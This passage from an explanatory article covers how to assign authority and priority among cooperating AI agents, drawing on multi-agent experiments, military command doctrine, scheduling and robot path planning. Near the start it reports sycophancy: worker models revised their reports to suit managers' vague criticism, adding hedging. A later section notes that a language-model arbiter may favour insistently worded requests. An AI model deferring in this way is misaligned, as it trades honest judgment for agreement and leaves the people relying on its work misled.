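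Two other comparisons suggest, less firmly, that revision lowered the scores. Reports scored an average of 0.14 points lower on clarity for each time the manager sent work back. However, managers may have sent back the weakest work, and excluding three runs in which the manager asked for a third revision and was refused halves the figure. In the 11 runs where the manager sent nothing back, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, but with so few runs this could be chance.

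The drafts are good evidence that revision added the hedging, but weaker evidence that it lowered the scores, because the comparison doesn't show what judges would have thought of the first drafts. Hedging can also be appropriate, since some reports drew on as few as five customer reviews. Counting words can't distinguish sensible caution from evasion.

The scores also warrant some caution because most were close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement, and the judges were the same models that had written the reports. The utility result holds whichever judge is left out, but the clarity result loses statistical significance without some of them. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written which. They preferred the flat report in only 21 of 39 clear choices, and one of them usually preferred the hierarchical report.

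The experiment also covers only one type of task and one manager prompt. Besides the manager's authority, the two kinds of team differed slightly in what the manager read. The hierarchical manager read the entire shared record after each step, while the flat manager read only the latest piece of work. This may explain part of the extra cost, and possibly some of the difference in quality.

The flat teams also had a manager, who enforced a fixed order of work. The experiment is therefore evidence about the power to demand revisions, and gives a lead no reason to avoid the power over order and timing that support provides.

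It does suggest a problem with coordinating authority. Workers faced no penalty for ignoring the manager, yet only one of 34 revisions came back unchanged. Agachan and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human ratings to go along with whoever corrects them. Unlike an officer, who knows that a request for consultation isn't an order, a model may treat any firmly worded comment as one. If the lead wants the test agent to give the release agent honest objections, she should tell the test agent explicitly that it may refuse.

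### Why other experiments favour hierarchy

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that hierarchical teams usually did better than flat ones. Its hierarchy is modelled on a company. Three executive agents plan the work and decide which other agents it needs. A drafter then answers the question, with help from a reviewer and a specialist if the executives think it necessary. A final pair of agents writes up the answer and checks its format. In the flat version, nearly all the same agents work as equals and share one conversation.

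Wang and colleagues tested both versions with three language models on three sets of questions about written passages. The hierarchy scored higher in seven of the nine combinations and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens in all nine. The gap in scores was widest on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer and for which the correct response is to say so. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, the hierarchy scored 63 and the flat team 31 on a 100-point measure of how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer. But on MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning about a long story, the flat team did better with two of the three models. With GPT-OSS-120B, the flat team answered 69% of the questions correctly and the hierarchy 59.5%.

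Hierarchy reduced token use here but increased it in the laptop experiment, probably because the executives in Wang and colleagues' system could leave out agents that a question didn't need, whereas the manager in the laptop experiment could only add rounds of work. This also makes it hard to attribute the better scores to authority. With GPT-5 mini, the flat team scored slightly lower on SQuAD 2.0 than a single agent did (29 against 31), so the hierarchy may have helped mainly by keeping the conversation small.

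Other research favours flat teams or finds no structure that is best overall. Agachan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Muralidharan, Kwak and An in which flat teams did better on four tests of commonsense and social reasoning. They also cite 2024 work by Zhang and colleagues, in which the better structure depended on the agents' traits. Kim and colleagues found in their comparison that it depended on the task.

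Agachan and colleagues suggest that giving a manager authority helps when it can verify the work and does harm when it can only give an opinion. A reviewer can check a short answer against the passage it came from, but has no similar way to check whether a business report has enough strategic depth. If the reviewer objects anyway, the writer has no new information to act on and may make its claims vaguer.

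This explanation fits SQuAD 2.0 and the laptop reports well, but MuSR is harder to explain because its questions have correct answers, yet flat teams did better with two models. This may be because the manager never sees the answer key, and checking a conclusion about a long story may be as hard as reaching it. If so, even when a correct answer exists, the manager needs a way of checking that is more reliable than the worker's reasoning. The study by Muralidharan and his co-authors raises a similar problem. Agachan and colleagues cite it as an example of flat teams doing well where answers are hard to verify, but elsewhere they describe the earlier comparisons as relying on short answers that are easy to verify.

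The laptop experiment suggests that unverifiable criticism does harm, but it can't show that verified criticism helps. The manager could have checked the laptops' specifications, but 85 of the 86 reports got every one right, so there was almost nothing to correct. Agachan and colleagues propose testing whether verified criticism helps by comparing revisions that follow a failed check with revisions that follow a manager's opinion.

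Even so, their advice to tie revisions to failed checks seems sensible for software, where checks are often quick to run. The release agent can verify whether the test agent has run every test on a list, or whether a test gives different results on unchanged code. It has no such check for a complaint that the tests aren't "thorough enough".

### Choosing a level

A lead can begin with the lowest level that will get the task done and go higher only for a specific reason.

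- Coordinating authority is enough when the agents mainly need to know each other's plans and a disagreement can wait for the lead. It is also the most that agents from different organisations are likely to accept from one another.
- Support is the better choice when order and timing matter but the supporting agent knows its own work best, especially if other agents need it too.
- Tactical control makes sense when each step depends on the result of the previous one, there is no time to negotiate, and the prioritised agent has the information to choose the next step.
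- Operational control is justified when a task needs nearly all of another agent's effort and may require it to change roles. The prioritised agent must also be able to manage it, and no other agent should depend on it in the meantime.

The lead can let the prioritised agent force revisions at any level of authority, for failed checks that she has listed in advance, and can limit the number of rounds.

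In the running example, these conditions favour support. The release agent would set the order of testing and the deadlines, while the test agent would choose the tests and report the results directly to the lead. For the final hour, the lead could give the release agent tactical control over runs on four of the ten machines. The release agent could send work back if a test on the agreed list was missing, but not because a test had failed and delayed the release.

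## Writing down who has priority for which task

When an American military commander orders one subordinate to support another, he sets out the terms in an establishing directive, either within a larger order or as a separate document. A lead who assigns one agent to support another can write down the terms in the same way.

### What the establishing directive contains

Joint Staff J7 recommends that the directive identify the supported and supporting commanders for each mission, along with the purpose of the support, the effect the superior wants and the scope of the action. It should also specify the forces and resources for the support, its time, place, level and duration, and its priority relative to other work. The commanders can then coordinate their plans without consulting their superior about every detail. If they can't agree on who gets what, the superior acts as the "referee".

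In the running example, suppose the patch, the release and the migration are all unfinished, and the lead has made the schema file the database agent's area. Her directive for the patch might contain the following.

| Item | Directive for the security patch |
|---|---|
| Agents | The security agent has priority. The database, test and release agents support it. |
| Purpose | Close the flaw before an attacker uses it |
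| Desired effect | The patch is live on every server, and the known attack fails |
| Scope | The login code and one new column in the users table |
| Resources | Four test machines, and the test agent's help ahead of its own work |
| Time and duration | From Monday at 9 a.m. until the patch is live, or until Wednesday at 6 p.m. if that comes sooner |
| Relative priority | Ahead of the release and the migration |
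| Disputes | The agents try to agree, then ask the lead. The security agent's order of work stands until she answers. |

The purpose explains why the work matters, and the desired effect lets the agents check whether it has been achieved. If the lead wrote only "make login secure", the security agent could keep finding improvements and hold its priority the whole time. The scope stops the agent from using this directive to claim machines for fixing a second flaw it discovers. The lead has to decide how urgent that flaw is.

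The directive has an end date in case the patch never works. Without one, a stuck security agent could hold four machines for weeks. The lead can renew the directive, but she then has to consider whether the patch should still come first.

### Why priority belongs to a task

Joint Staff J7 illustrates priorities with a small table for a joint task force. The version below has the military abbreviations spelled out and the rows in order of priority.

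| Priority | Task | Supported commander | Supporting commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raids on high-value targets | Special operations | Ground, air |
| 2 | Offensive operations | Ground | Special operations, air |
| 3 | Countering ballistic missiles | Air | Special operations |

Each commander is the supported commander for one task and a supporting commander for at least one other. The air commander leads the work against missiles, but both tasks on which he supports someone else have higher priority. Joint Staff J7 reminds supporting commanders that the help they owe may take priority over one of their own missions.

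If a ranking of the commanders themselves always put special operations first, the least important special operations job would take precedence over the main ground attack. The ranking also wouldn't show who directs whom when the special operations and ground commanders work together, because that depends on whether they are conducting a raid or an offensive.

Military task forces have used overlapping relationships of this kind. Luck and Findlay (2007), in *JTF level Command Relationships & Joint Force Organization*, describe how each division in the Iraq war was the supported commander in its own area, with help from aircraft, special operations forces and specialised task forces. When one of those task forces had a directed mission, it became the supported commander and the divisions had to help it. Luck and Findlay advise superiors to expect several supported commanders at once and to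 set clear priorities among their tasks. They also report that when these relationships are unclear, confusion often arises between a task force and outside forces working in its area.

For the four software agents, the lead's table might look like this.

| Priority | Task | Prioritised agent | Supporting agents and their help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patch the flaw | Security | Database: add the new column. Test: check the patch before doing other work. Release: leave the login code alone. |
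| 2 | Ship the version | Release | Test: test the version. Database: keep the schema file unchanged once the new column is in. Security: check the final build. |
| 3 | Migrate the data | Database | Test: update the sample data. Security: check who can read the new tables. |

The table sets the order of changes to the schema file. The database agent adds the security agent's column, leaves the file alone until the version ships, and then splits the users table. The priorities also prevent a deadlock between the security and database agents, which each need the other's help. If both requests arrive at once, the database agent adds the column before the security agent checks the new tables.

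The test agent supports all three tasks but leads none. Its standing job of keeping the test suite sound isn't in the table, so the other agents could reasonably give that job no priority. If the lead doesn't want that, she needs to add a fourth row for test suite upkeep.

### Operation Anaconda

Operation Anaconda, an American-led attack on al-Qaeda fighters in Afghanistan in March 2002, is a well-known case of unclear command relationships. Participants disagree about how much those relationships mattered.

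*Operation Anaconda* (Kugler, Baranick and Binnendijk, 2009), a study from the US National Defense University, describes a plan in which friendly Afghan troops would drive enemy fighters in the Shahikot Valley towards American infantry. The planners expected the battle to last two or three days and need only limited air support. But the Afghan troops withdrew early, which removed about half of the planned ground force, and bad weather kept about half of the American infantry from arriving on the first day. The enemy was also much stronger than expected. The infantry suddenly needed far more air support than anyone had prepared for. The Americans won after two weeks, with eight dead and more than 50 wounded.

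General Tommy Franks ran the war from Florida through separate commanders for land, air and special operations forces. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Echoes of Anaconda*, special operations planners devised the attack and decided in early February to ask an Army headquarters under Major General Franklin Hagenbeck to take tactical control. Hagenbeck and the land commander received a briefing on 17 February, 11 days before the planned start. Andres and Hukill, who both worked for Air Force institutions, write that the air commander became involved only two days before the planned start. They argue that the plan therefore did not use airpower properly, and that this contributed directly to the near disaster on the first day.

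Major Mark Davis, an Army officer, went further in a 2004 thesis that blamed the command structure for most of what went wrong. *Was Operation Anaconda ill-fated from start?* (Grossman, 2004) reports his findings and the reactions of the generals involved. Davis found that three different commanders could give orders to the same two special operations task forces, and that the land commander was often unaware of orders from the special operations commander. Hagenbeck led the battle without operational control of all the forces in it, and he couldn't direct the special operations troops on Takur Ghar, the mountain where seven of the eight Americans died. Davis argued that Franks should have raised Hagenbeck to the same level as the land and air commanders, or else named supported and supporting commanders and made sure everyone knew who they were.

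Hagenbeck told Grossman that his authority had been "more in name than reality", but he thought command problems had little effect on the outcome. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, the air commander at the time, also doubted Davis's conclusions. Both men had their own decisions to defend, but other officers also put more weight on poor planning and poor communication between leaders. Davis himself told Grossman that Hagenbeck's staff hadn't sought much outside help because "they didn't think they had a problem", which is a reason to doubt that the command structure explains everything.

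Kugler and colleagues trace many of the difficulties to the collapse of the battle plan on the first day. They also found that the joint command structure was not well established, and made unity of command and joint planning the first of their six lessons. They relied on workshops and interviews with participants, and acknowledge that memories of the battle differ. Lyle, an Air Force major, reports in *Operation Anaconda* that after seven years of debate, key figures on both sides mostly agreed that better coordination beforehand would have reduced the risk. This claim is more modest than Davis's, because people can fail to coordinate even when they know who supports whom.

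An establishing directive could have named the air commander as a supporting commander as soon as Hagenbeck took charge, which would have given the air commander's staff a reason to join the planning weeks earlier. It might also have led the two staffs to discuss where special operations teams would be. Kugler and colleagues report that planned air strikes stopped on the first day because such teams were in the area. A directive couldn't have changed the weather or corrected the estimate of enemy strength.

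However, a directive based on Hagenbeck's own expectations would have asked for very little air support. A lead writing a directive should therefore ask the prioritised agent what help it would need if its plan failed. For example, the release agent may not expect to need the database agent after the new version ships. But if that version corrupts customer records, the database agent should know in advance that restoring them is part of its job.

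### Dividing ten test machines

The priority table ranks the tasks but doesn't determine how much of a shared resource each one gets. Suppose the patch needs four test machines, the release five and the migration four. Together they need 13, but the company has only 10.

Under strict priority, the lead meets each task's needs in full before moving on to the next. The patch gets four machines, the release gets five and the migration gets the one that is left.

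Alternatively, she can guarantee every task at least two machines. This uses six, and she hands out the other four in order of priority. The patch gets two more, which brings it to the four it needs, and the release gets the last two.

| Rule | Patch | Release | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines needed | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Strict priority | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Guaranteed minimum of two | 4 | 4 | 2 |

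To compare the rules' drawbacks, suppose each task takes four hours when it has all the machines it needs. The patch then needs 16 machine-hours of testing, the release 20 and the migration 16. Suppose also that tests can run for longer on fewer machines, and that a task can use any machine that becomes free, up to the number it needs.

Under strict priority, the patch and the release both finish after four hours. The migration has completed only four of its 16 machine-hours by then. It moves to four machines and finishes three hours later, after seven hours in total.

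With the guaranteed minimum, the patch still finishes after four hours. The release then has four machine-hours of work left, which take another 48 minutes on five machines. The migration has eight left and finishes after six hours in total. The guarantee delays the release by 48 minutes and brings the migration forward by an hour.

The results change if a task can't run on fewer machines. Suppose each migration test copies data from one machine to another and so needs two at once. Under strict priority, the migration's single machine would sit idle for four hours. If instead the release needs five machines at once, the guarantee leaves it with four that it can't use, so it has to wait for the patch to finish and ships four hours late. Before the lead sets a minimum, she should find out the fewest machines each task can run on.

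If patches and releases keep arriving, the migration may face a more serious problem called starvation, in which higher-priority work keeps taking the resources a task needs. Suppose the ten machines are available for four hours every afternoon, and a new patch and a new release together need nine of them each time. The migration gets the remaining machine and takes four afternoons. If the other tasks grow to need all ten machines, the migration never finishes. If it is guaranteed two machines, it takes two afternoons in either case. Starvation is easy to overlook because each day's allocation follows the rule.

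Another remedy is to raise a task's priority the longer it waits, which computer scientists call ageing. The lead could move the migration up one place for every week without progress. She would then need to stop waiting tasks from overtaking urgent work, or after two weeks a routine migration would outrank a security patch.

A guarantee also takes machines from tasks in the middle of the table. Suppose the lead adds a fourth row for maintaining the test suite and guarantees it one machine. The four minimums use seven machines. Two of the remaining three go to the patch and one to the release, so the final allocation is four, three, two and one. The patch loses no machines, but the release gets three instead of the five it would get under strict priority. If the lead wants to protect several minor tasks, she should check how many machines are left for the second most important task.

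Strict priority is a reasonable choice when there are few tasks, no new ones will be added, and the lowest-priority task has no deadline. When work keeps arriving, it is safer to guarantee lower-priority tasks a small share of capacity.

### A fixed table, an arbiter or a contract

A lead could also have an arbiter agent decide who gets what as each request comes in. An arbiter can consider facts she didn't foresee when she wrote the table. For example, if the release needs five machines and only four are free, the arbiter could lend those four to the migration until a fifth becomes free.

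Agents can't plan around a decision that an arbiter hasn't made yet. If a fixed table sets priority, the database agent knows on Monday that it will have two machines that afternoon. An arbiter would make it ask, which gives it a reason to describe its request as urgent. If the arbiter is a language model, the most insistently worded request may get the machines. An arbiter also uses time and tokens on each request, whereas a simple program can apply the table instantly and give the same answer every time.

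In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) discuss how agents should hand tasks to one another. They consider a central agent that tracks all the tasks and reassigns them when circumstances change, such as when a higher-priority task arrives. They warn that reassignment can become unstable, with a task passing back and forth between agents that are barely qualified to do it. To prevent this, they suggest waiting periods or fees that rise with each change. A lead could apply a simple version by letting her arbiter move each machine at most once an hour.

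Tomašev and colleagues prefer markets to central control for large networks of agents. In their proposal, agents bid for tasks, and the two sides then agree to a smart contract, which is a program that carries out the agreed terms automatically. Its terms include:

- what the agent must achieve and how someone will verify it
- the agent's role, its limits and how much it may decide for itself
- how often it reports, and who may see its data
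- penalties for breaking the contract, and compensation if the other side cancels the task
- conditions for renegotiating, and a procedure for disputes

Both sides risk money in a dispute. The agent doing the work puts down a deposit before it starts. The side that assigned the work then has a fixed period to challenge the result, and must match the deposit to do so. If a program can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.

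Many of these terms resemble those of an establishing directive, but a contract covers only its two parties. The test agent could sign three contracts, promising four machines to the security agent, five to the release agent and four to the database agent. Each would be valid, but the test agent couldn't honour all of them, and someone would still have to rank the tasks. A common superior can do that with a single table. Agents from different companies have no such superior, so they have more use for contracts.

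The financial terms also make less sense within one company. If the database agent pays a penalty to the release agent, the money only moves between two of the company's budgets. The argument that central control doesn't scale is also weak when there are only four agents.

Compensation for cancelled work is still worth borrowing, because the military list of contents has nothing like it. The lead could add a rule that an agent whose test run is interrupted for a more important task gets its machines back before anyone else starts a new run. The database agent would then have less reason to resist giving up its machines.

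Tomašev and colleagues also make the response to a problem depend on whether the task can be undone. The system may automatically reassign a reversible task that fails, but it has to stop a critical, irreversible one or ask a person. The same distinction could limit what an arbiter decides. The arbiter could safely lend out a test machine, since it can take the machine back, but it shouldn't be able to approve splitting the live users table.

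Their proposal is a framework, and most of it still needs testing. *AESP* (2026), which describes a protocol for economic transactions by AI agents, turns parts of the framework into a more specific design. A program applies eight fixed checks, and a queue holds cases for people to review.

A lead could divide decisions in a similar way. A program would allocate machines according to the table, including the guaranteed minimums. An arbiter would handle requests that the table doesn't cover, but couldn't take machines from the patch or reduce any task below its minimum. The lead would make any irreversible decisions. If the arbiter keeps getting the same kind of request, the lead can add a rule for it to the table.

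## Planning around the prioritised agent's plan

The lead's priority table determines whose task comes first, but the other agents still have to fit their work around that task. Roboticists have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s in which several robots share a floor and mustn't collide. A common method is to plan the top-ranked robot's route first, then plan the other robots' routes to avoid it. This method is fast, but it sometimes fails to find a plan when one exists.

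### Planning one agent at a time

Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez (1987), in *On Multiple Moving Objects*, set out this method, which roboticists call prioritised planning. It works as follows.

1. Put the agents in order of priority.
2. Plan the first agent's route around walls and other fixed obstacles, as if the other agents weren't there.
3. Plan the second agent's route around the fixed obstacles and the first agent, whose position at every moment is now known.
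4. Continue down the order. Each agent treats those above it as moving obstacles and ignores those below it.

A cell may be occupied at one moment and free at the next, so each search has to cover times as well as places. An agent can then avoid another by going round it or waiting for it to pass.

The alternative to prioritised planning is joint planning, which considers all the agents at once. If ten robots share a floor of 100 cells, there are 100^10, or 10^20, combinations of positions. Prioritised planning runs a separate search for each robot. If each search covers 100 cells at 100 moments, it has 10,000 combinations of place and time to consider, for a total of 100,000. Even with this saving, Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez's program took almost seven minutes on a 1980s computer to plan for four sliding objects and about 36 minutes for three jointed arms. Prioritised planning is still among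 the most widely used methods for planning robots' paths, according to *From Theory to Practice* (2025).

Priority here requires the lower-ranked agent only to avoid the higher-ranked one, not to help it. Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez mention helping as one natural reason to give a robot lower priority, and note that two robots may swap ranks during a task. A supporting agent has to both avoid and help the prioritised agent.

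### How the wrong order leaves no route

Suppose five cells lie in a row. Agent A has to go from cell 1 to cell 5, and agent B from cell 5 to cell 1. At each step, an agent can move one cell or wait. An agent may enter a cell as the other leaves it, but they can't swap places. A lay-by beside cell 4 has room for one agent.

If A plans first, it goes straight down the corridor and arrives at step 4. B then finds a route that uses the lay-by.

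| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B's cell | 5 | 4 | lay-by | lay-by | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If B plans first, it also goes straight down the corridor, reaching cell 3 at step 2. This leaves A with no route, because it can't get to the lay-by with B in the way and can't stay in cell 1, where B is going.

In the first plan, B needed the detour to get past A. An earlier method by Kant and Zucker, which Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez discuss, fixed each robot's path and changed only its speed, so it could not have got B past A. Similarly, a supporting agent that may delay its work but not change it will sometimes be unable to fit that work around the prioritised agent's plan.

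The lay-by could instead be beside cell 3. If A then plans first and takes its shortest route, it enters cell 3 at step 2. B has to pass through cell 3 to reach the lay-by and can't get there before A, so B has no route. The corridor is symmetrical, so planning B first fails too. But the agents can pass each other if A waits one step at the start.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
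| A's cell | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B's cell | 5 | 4 | 3 | lay-by | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A arrives at step 5 and B at step 6. Prioritised planning doesn't find this plan because it searches for A's path while ignoring B, so A never waits. Yet A needs the plan as much as B does, since it can't reach cell 5 while B is stuck in the corridor. A prioritised agent may therefore have to yield even to get its own task done.

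Ma, Harabor and colleagues (2018) prove in *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* that these failures are general. Some problems have a solution that no fixed priority order can find, and others can be solved with only one order. Even the right order can fail if the first agent has two equally short routes and picks the one that traps another agent.

A fixed order can also produce a plan that works but is slower than necessary. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which the agents' arrival times add up to 48 in the best plan, but to at least 49 under any fixed order. In the best plan, one agent goes ahead of another at an early crossing and gives way to it at a later one. A fixed order rules this out because, as *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) points out, the lower-priority agent has to avoid the other for its entire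 journey. This is another reason for the lead to attach priority to tasks, and sometimes to a single file or machine within a task.

### Searching for an order that works

If one order fails, the planner can try another, but the number of possible orders grows from six for three agents to 3,628,800 for ten. Priority-Based Search, which Ma and colleagues introduced, avoids checking them all by ranking two agents only when their routes collide.

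The search starts with no ranking and gives every agent its shortest route. When it finds a collision, it tries both ways of ranking the two agents involved. For each ranking, it finds a new route for the lower-ranked agent and for any agent further down whose route now collides with that of an agent above it. It then continues with the ranking that gives the lower total travel time, and returns to the other only if it reaches a dead end.

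In the corridor with the lay-by beside cell 4, the two shortest routes collide in cell 3. Ranking B above A leaves A without a route, so the search ranks A above B and finds the plan in the first table. With the lay-by beside cell 3, both rankings fail and the search reports that there is no solution. Any plan the search returns is free of collisions, but it may not find a plan, and a plan it does find may not be the best one.

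Ma and colleagues tested the search on grids of 20 by 20 cells, with random starting points and destinations. Where they could compare its plans with the best possible ones, total travel time was never more than 4% worse. Planning in a fixed order often found no plan in these tests, and an arbitrary fixed order gave plans more than 5% worse than the best, often much worse. On a large map from a computer game, the search planned for 600 agents in about 35 seconds on a laptop. It expanded only about 183 partial rankings on average, although 600 agents form 179,700 pairs. This test was relatively easy, however, because agents disappeared from the map on arrival and so couldn't block others after that.

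Ranking agents with short journeys first gave good plans when it worked, but it failed more often than the other fixed orders because those agents arrived early, stopped, and blocked the others. A software agent blocks others in the same way if it finishes its task but keeps its lock on a file or its claim on a test machine, so a reservation should end as soon as the work does.

A designer can also give Priority-Based Search some rankings to start from. If any are wrong, the search may find no plan, and Ma and colleagues give an example where one wrong ranking is enough. A lead should therefore fix only the rankings she has a reason for. In the running example, she might rank the patch first but let a planning program decide whether the release or the migration gets the machines first on a given afternoon.

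### Layouts in which any order works

Another remedy is to change the layout so that the priority order can't cause a failure. Čáp, Vokřínek and Kleiner studied what they call well-formed infrastructures, where every agent can wait at its starting point or destination for as long as necessary without blocking anyone. Ma and colleagues proved that any order works in such a place, because each agent can wait at its starting point until every higher-priority agent has arrived and then take its shortest route.

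The corridor isn't well-formed, because A and B start and finish in cells they both need to use. It becomes well-formed if each end gets two parking bays, one for the agent that starts there and one for the agent that finishes there. If A goes first, it takes six steps to move from its bay to the one at the far end. B can enter the corridor as A leaves, and arrives at step 11. If B goes first, the times are reversed. Both orders work, but the second agent waits five steps.

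The method in the proof can be very slow because only one agent moves at a time. Ordinary prioritised planning is usually faster, since it lets agents move at the same time where their routes permit. However, the first agent's shortest route may run through a place where another agent is waiting. *Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots* (2014) describes a revised version that prevents this by making each robot also avoid the starting positions of lower-priority robots. The paper proves that this version always finds a plan when robots move between the endpoints of a suitable layout. The guarantee also holds for a decentralised variant, in which the robots plan in parallel without a central planner.

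A warehouse with more room for robots to wait has less room for goods. *From Theory to Practice* reports finding no earlier work on designing well-formed layouts that make the best use of space.

In software, the equivalent of the parking bay is a branch, a separate copy of the code that is easy to create and lets an agent work without affecting the others until it merges its changes. The release agent can leave half-finished work on a branch for a week without blocking anyone. Branches don't settle conflicts about what the merged code should look like, though, and a shared database is harder to copy. A migration that stops halfway through the live users table blocks everyone who needs that table. The lead should split such work into steps that each leave the table usable, so that the database agent can wait safely between them.

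### Priorities that change at every step

Prioritised planning and Priority-Based Search both plan whole journeys. Priority Inheritance with Backtracking (PIBT), which Keisuke Okumura and colleagues developed, plans one step at a time.

At each step, the agents choose their next cells in order of priority. Suppose Y needs a cell that X, a lower-ranked agent, occupies. X temporarily inherits Y's priority, an idea from computer scheduling, and has to choose another cell before agents that normally outrank it. X may push a third agent out of the way in turn. If X can't move, it reports this to Y, which has to choose a different cell. Each agent's priority rises until the agent reaches its destination, and then drops. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) explains that every agent still on its way therefore eventually gets the highest priority. This resembles the ageing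 rule that stops a routine migration from waiting forever.

The guarantee depends on the layout, and *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) gives the condition that every cell must lie on a loop. The top-ranked agent can then always push the others out of its way, so every agent eventually reaches its destination. The agents may not all be at their destinations at the same time, because an agent drops to low priority once it arrives and may have to move for another.

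PIBT fails in the corridor, which has no loops. Suppose the lay-by is beside cell 3 and A has the higher priority. The agents move to cells 2 and 4, and A then takes cell 3 while B waits. A needs cell 4 next, so B backs into cell 5. Once A is in cell 4, it needs cell 5, but B has nowhere to go. Both agents' priorities keep rising at the same rate, so A always has the higher priority and neither agent moves again. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) describes this kind of deadlock and resolves it with temporary priorities. If B briefly outranked A, it could push A back as far as the lay-by and get past.

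PIBT plans quickly enough for very large groups, but *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) notes that the plan for a step can be arbitrarily bad, because the top-ranked agent always takes its best move even if this delays all the others. The paper proposes a version that keeps improving the plan for each step while there is time.

PIBT also assumes that an agent can leave its cell as soon as another needs it. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) modifies the algorithm for robots that have to turn on the spot before they can drive off. Such a robot may agree to move and still be in the way at the next step, which breaks the reasoning behind PIBT. Test machines can also take time to free up. If the security agent needs a machine on which the database agent is running a test, the database agent may need ten minutes to save its results,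 and the security agent's plan should allow for this delay.

Planning one step at a time works well for resources that agents can easily give back. For example, a program could assign the ten test machines for only the next hour, then reconsider. Planning this way works poorly for a migration, because the database agent can't undo a half-finished table split as easily as a robot can back out of a cell.

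### Publishing a work plan

Prioritised planning for work instead of routes requires the prioritised agent to publish what it will use and when. The other agents then plan around those reservations, in order of priority. For Monday, the security agent might publish these reservations.

| Resource | Security agent's reservation |
|---|---|
| Login code | Nobody else edits it from 9 a.m. until the patch is live |
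| Schema file | The database agent adds a date column called "last_verified" by 11 a.m. Nobody else changes the users table until the patch is live |
| Test machines | Four machines from noon to 4 p.m. |
| Test agent | Available from noon to 4 p.m. |

The release agent plans next. It can work on any feature that doesn't touch the login code and can reserve up to six machines while the patch is being tested. The database agent adds the column and then writes migration scripts in its own files. The test agent updates its sample data in the morning, since it will be busy in the afternoon.

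Sarkar's shared log records which tasks agents have claimed. A reservation also records what each task will use, so two agents with different tasks can see that they need the same file. Reservations allow more parallel work than making one agent finish before another starts, because the second agent waits only for what it shares with the first.

The comparison with robots is limited because agents can break each other's code even when they edit different files, whereas robots in different cells don't collide. This is why the schema reservation specifies the column's name and type. An agent writing code to read the column needs those details more than it needs to know when somebody will edit the file. The prioritised agent should publish every decision that other agents' code will depend on, even if no one else will edit the code where it makes that decision.

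Robots' movements are also much easier to time. A robot takes about as long to cross a cell each time, whereas a coding agent may take five minutes or several hours to fix a bug. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014), a thesis about robots at road intersections, suggests a way to cope with such delays. Its planner sets only the order in which two robots cross, rather than an exact trajectory for each, and the robots adjust their speed in any way that preserves that order. If the first robot is late, the second waits and the plan remains valid.

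The security agent could do the same by publishing "the migration may change the users table once the patch is live" instead of "after 4 p.m." The database agent then won't start too early if the patch is late, or wait longer than it needs to if the patch is early. Fixed times are still useful for machines, because nobody can reserve the idle hours around a task whose start is unknown. A reservation can combine the two by including a starting condition and an expiry time.

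The lesson from the second corridor also applies here. Suppose the ten machines are available from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on Monday, and the database agent wants to rehearse the migration on seven of them for four hours without a break. The patch needs four machines for four hours and will be ready for testing at noon. If the security agent reserves noon to 4 p.m., only six machines are free during that time. That leaves the rehearsal three hours before noon and one hour after 4 p.m., so it can't happen on Monday. If the patch waits until 1 p.m., the rehearsal can run from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. and the patch from 1 p.m. to 5 p.m.

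Delaying the patch by an hour saves the migration a day, but the lead might reasonably refuse if attackers are already using the flaw. The security agent should publish its slack as well as its preferred time, for instance by reserving four machines "for any four hours between noon and 5 p.m., noon preferred", because otherwise she can't consider the trade. If she agrees to the later start, she should also require the rehearsal to release its machines at 1 p.m., even if it is unfinished. Otherwise, the lowest-priority task could keep delaying the most urgent one.

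An agent that can't fit its work around the reservations should report which reservation blocks it and the smallest change that would help. Kawabe and Takano's robot planner lets a language model decide when to pass a failed plan up to the next level. A lead could set a firmer rule that lets the prioritised agent grant any change within its published slack and requires it to refer all other requests to her.

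### When the published plan changes

Prioritised planning assumes that the first agent's plan stays the same once the others have planned around it. But the security agent may later discover that its new column has to hold a time as well as a date. The database agent then has to alter the column, and the test agent has to correct its sample data. The release agent can carry on because it doesn't use the column.

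Priority-Based Search handles a similar situation when it gives an agent a new route, and the same procedure works here. It starts from the agent whose plan has changed and moves down the priority order, and an agent replans only if its plan now conflicts with a higher-priority agent's plan. A new plan may cause conflicts lower in the order but never higher, so the process ends after one pass. If an agent has no plan left that fits, the process fails and the lead would have to step in.

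Edmund Durfee and Victor Lesser developed partial global planning in the 1980s, a more flexible approach that doesn't need a fixed order of agents. Each agent plans its own work and sends a summary to the agents it might affect, listing the main steps, their order and how long each should take. An agent that receives summaries combines those that serve a common goal into a partial global plan. The agent then looks for duplicated work and a better order of steps, changes its own plan to match, and tells the others. The plan is partial because it covers only the agents and steps relevant to that goal, and no agent needs to know everything.

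Agents may have different versions of the joint plan for a while, because messages take time and plans keep changing. Durfee and Lesser (1988), in *Predictability Versus Responsiveness*, examine the resulting dilemma. Agents can coordinate only if they can predict what the others will do, which is a reason to stick to published plans, but they also have to respond to new information, which can mean changing them. Durfee and Lesser tried different balances between predictability and responsiveness in a simulated network of problem-solving programs and showed how each balance affected the network's behaviour.

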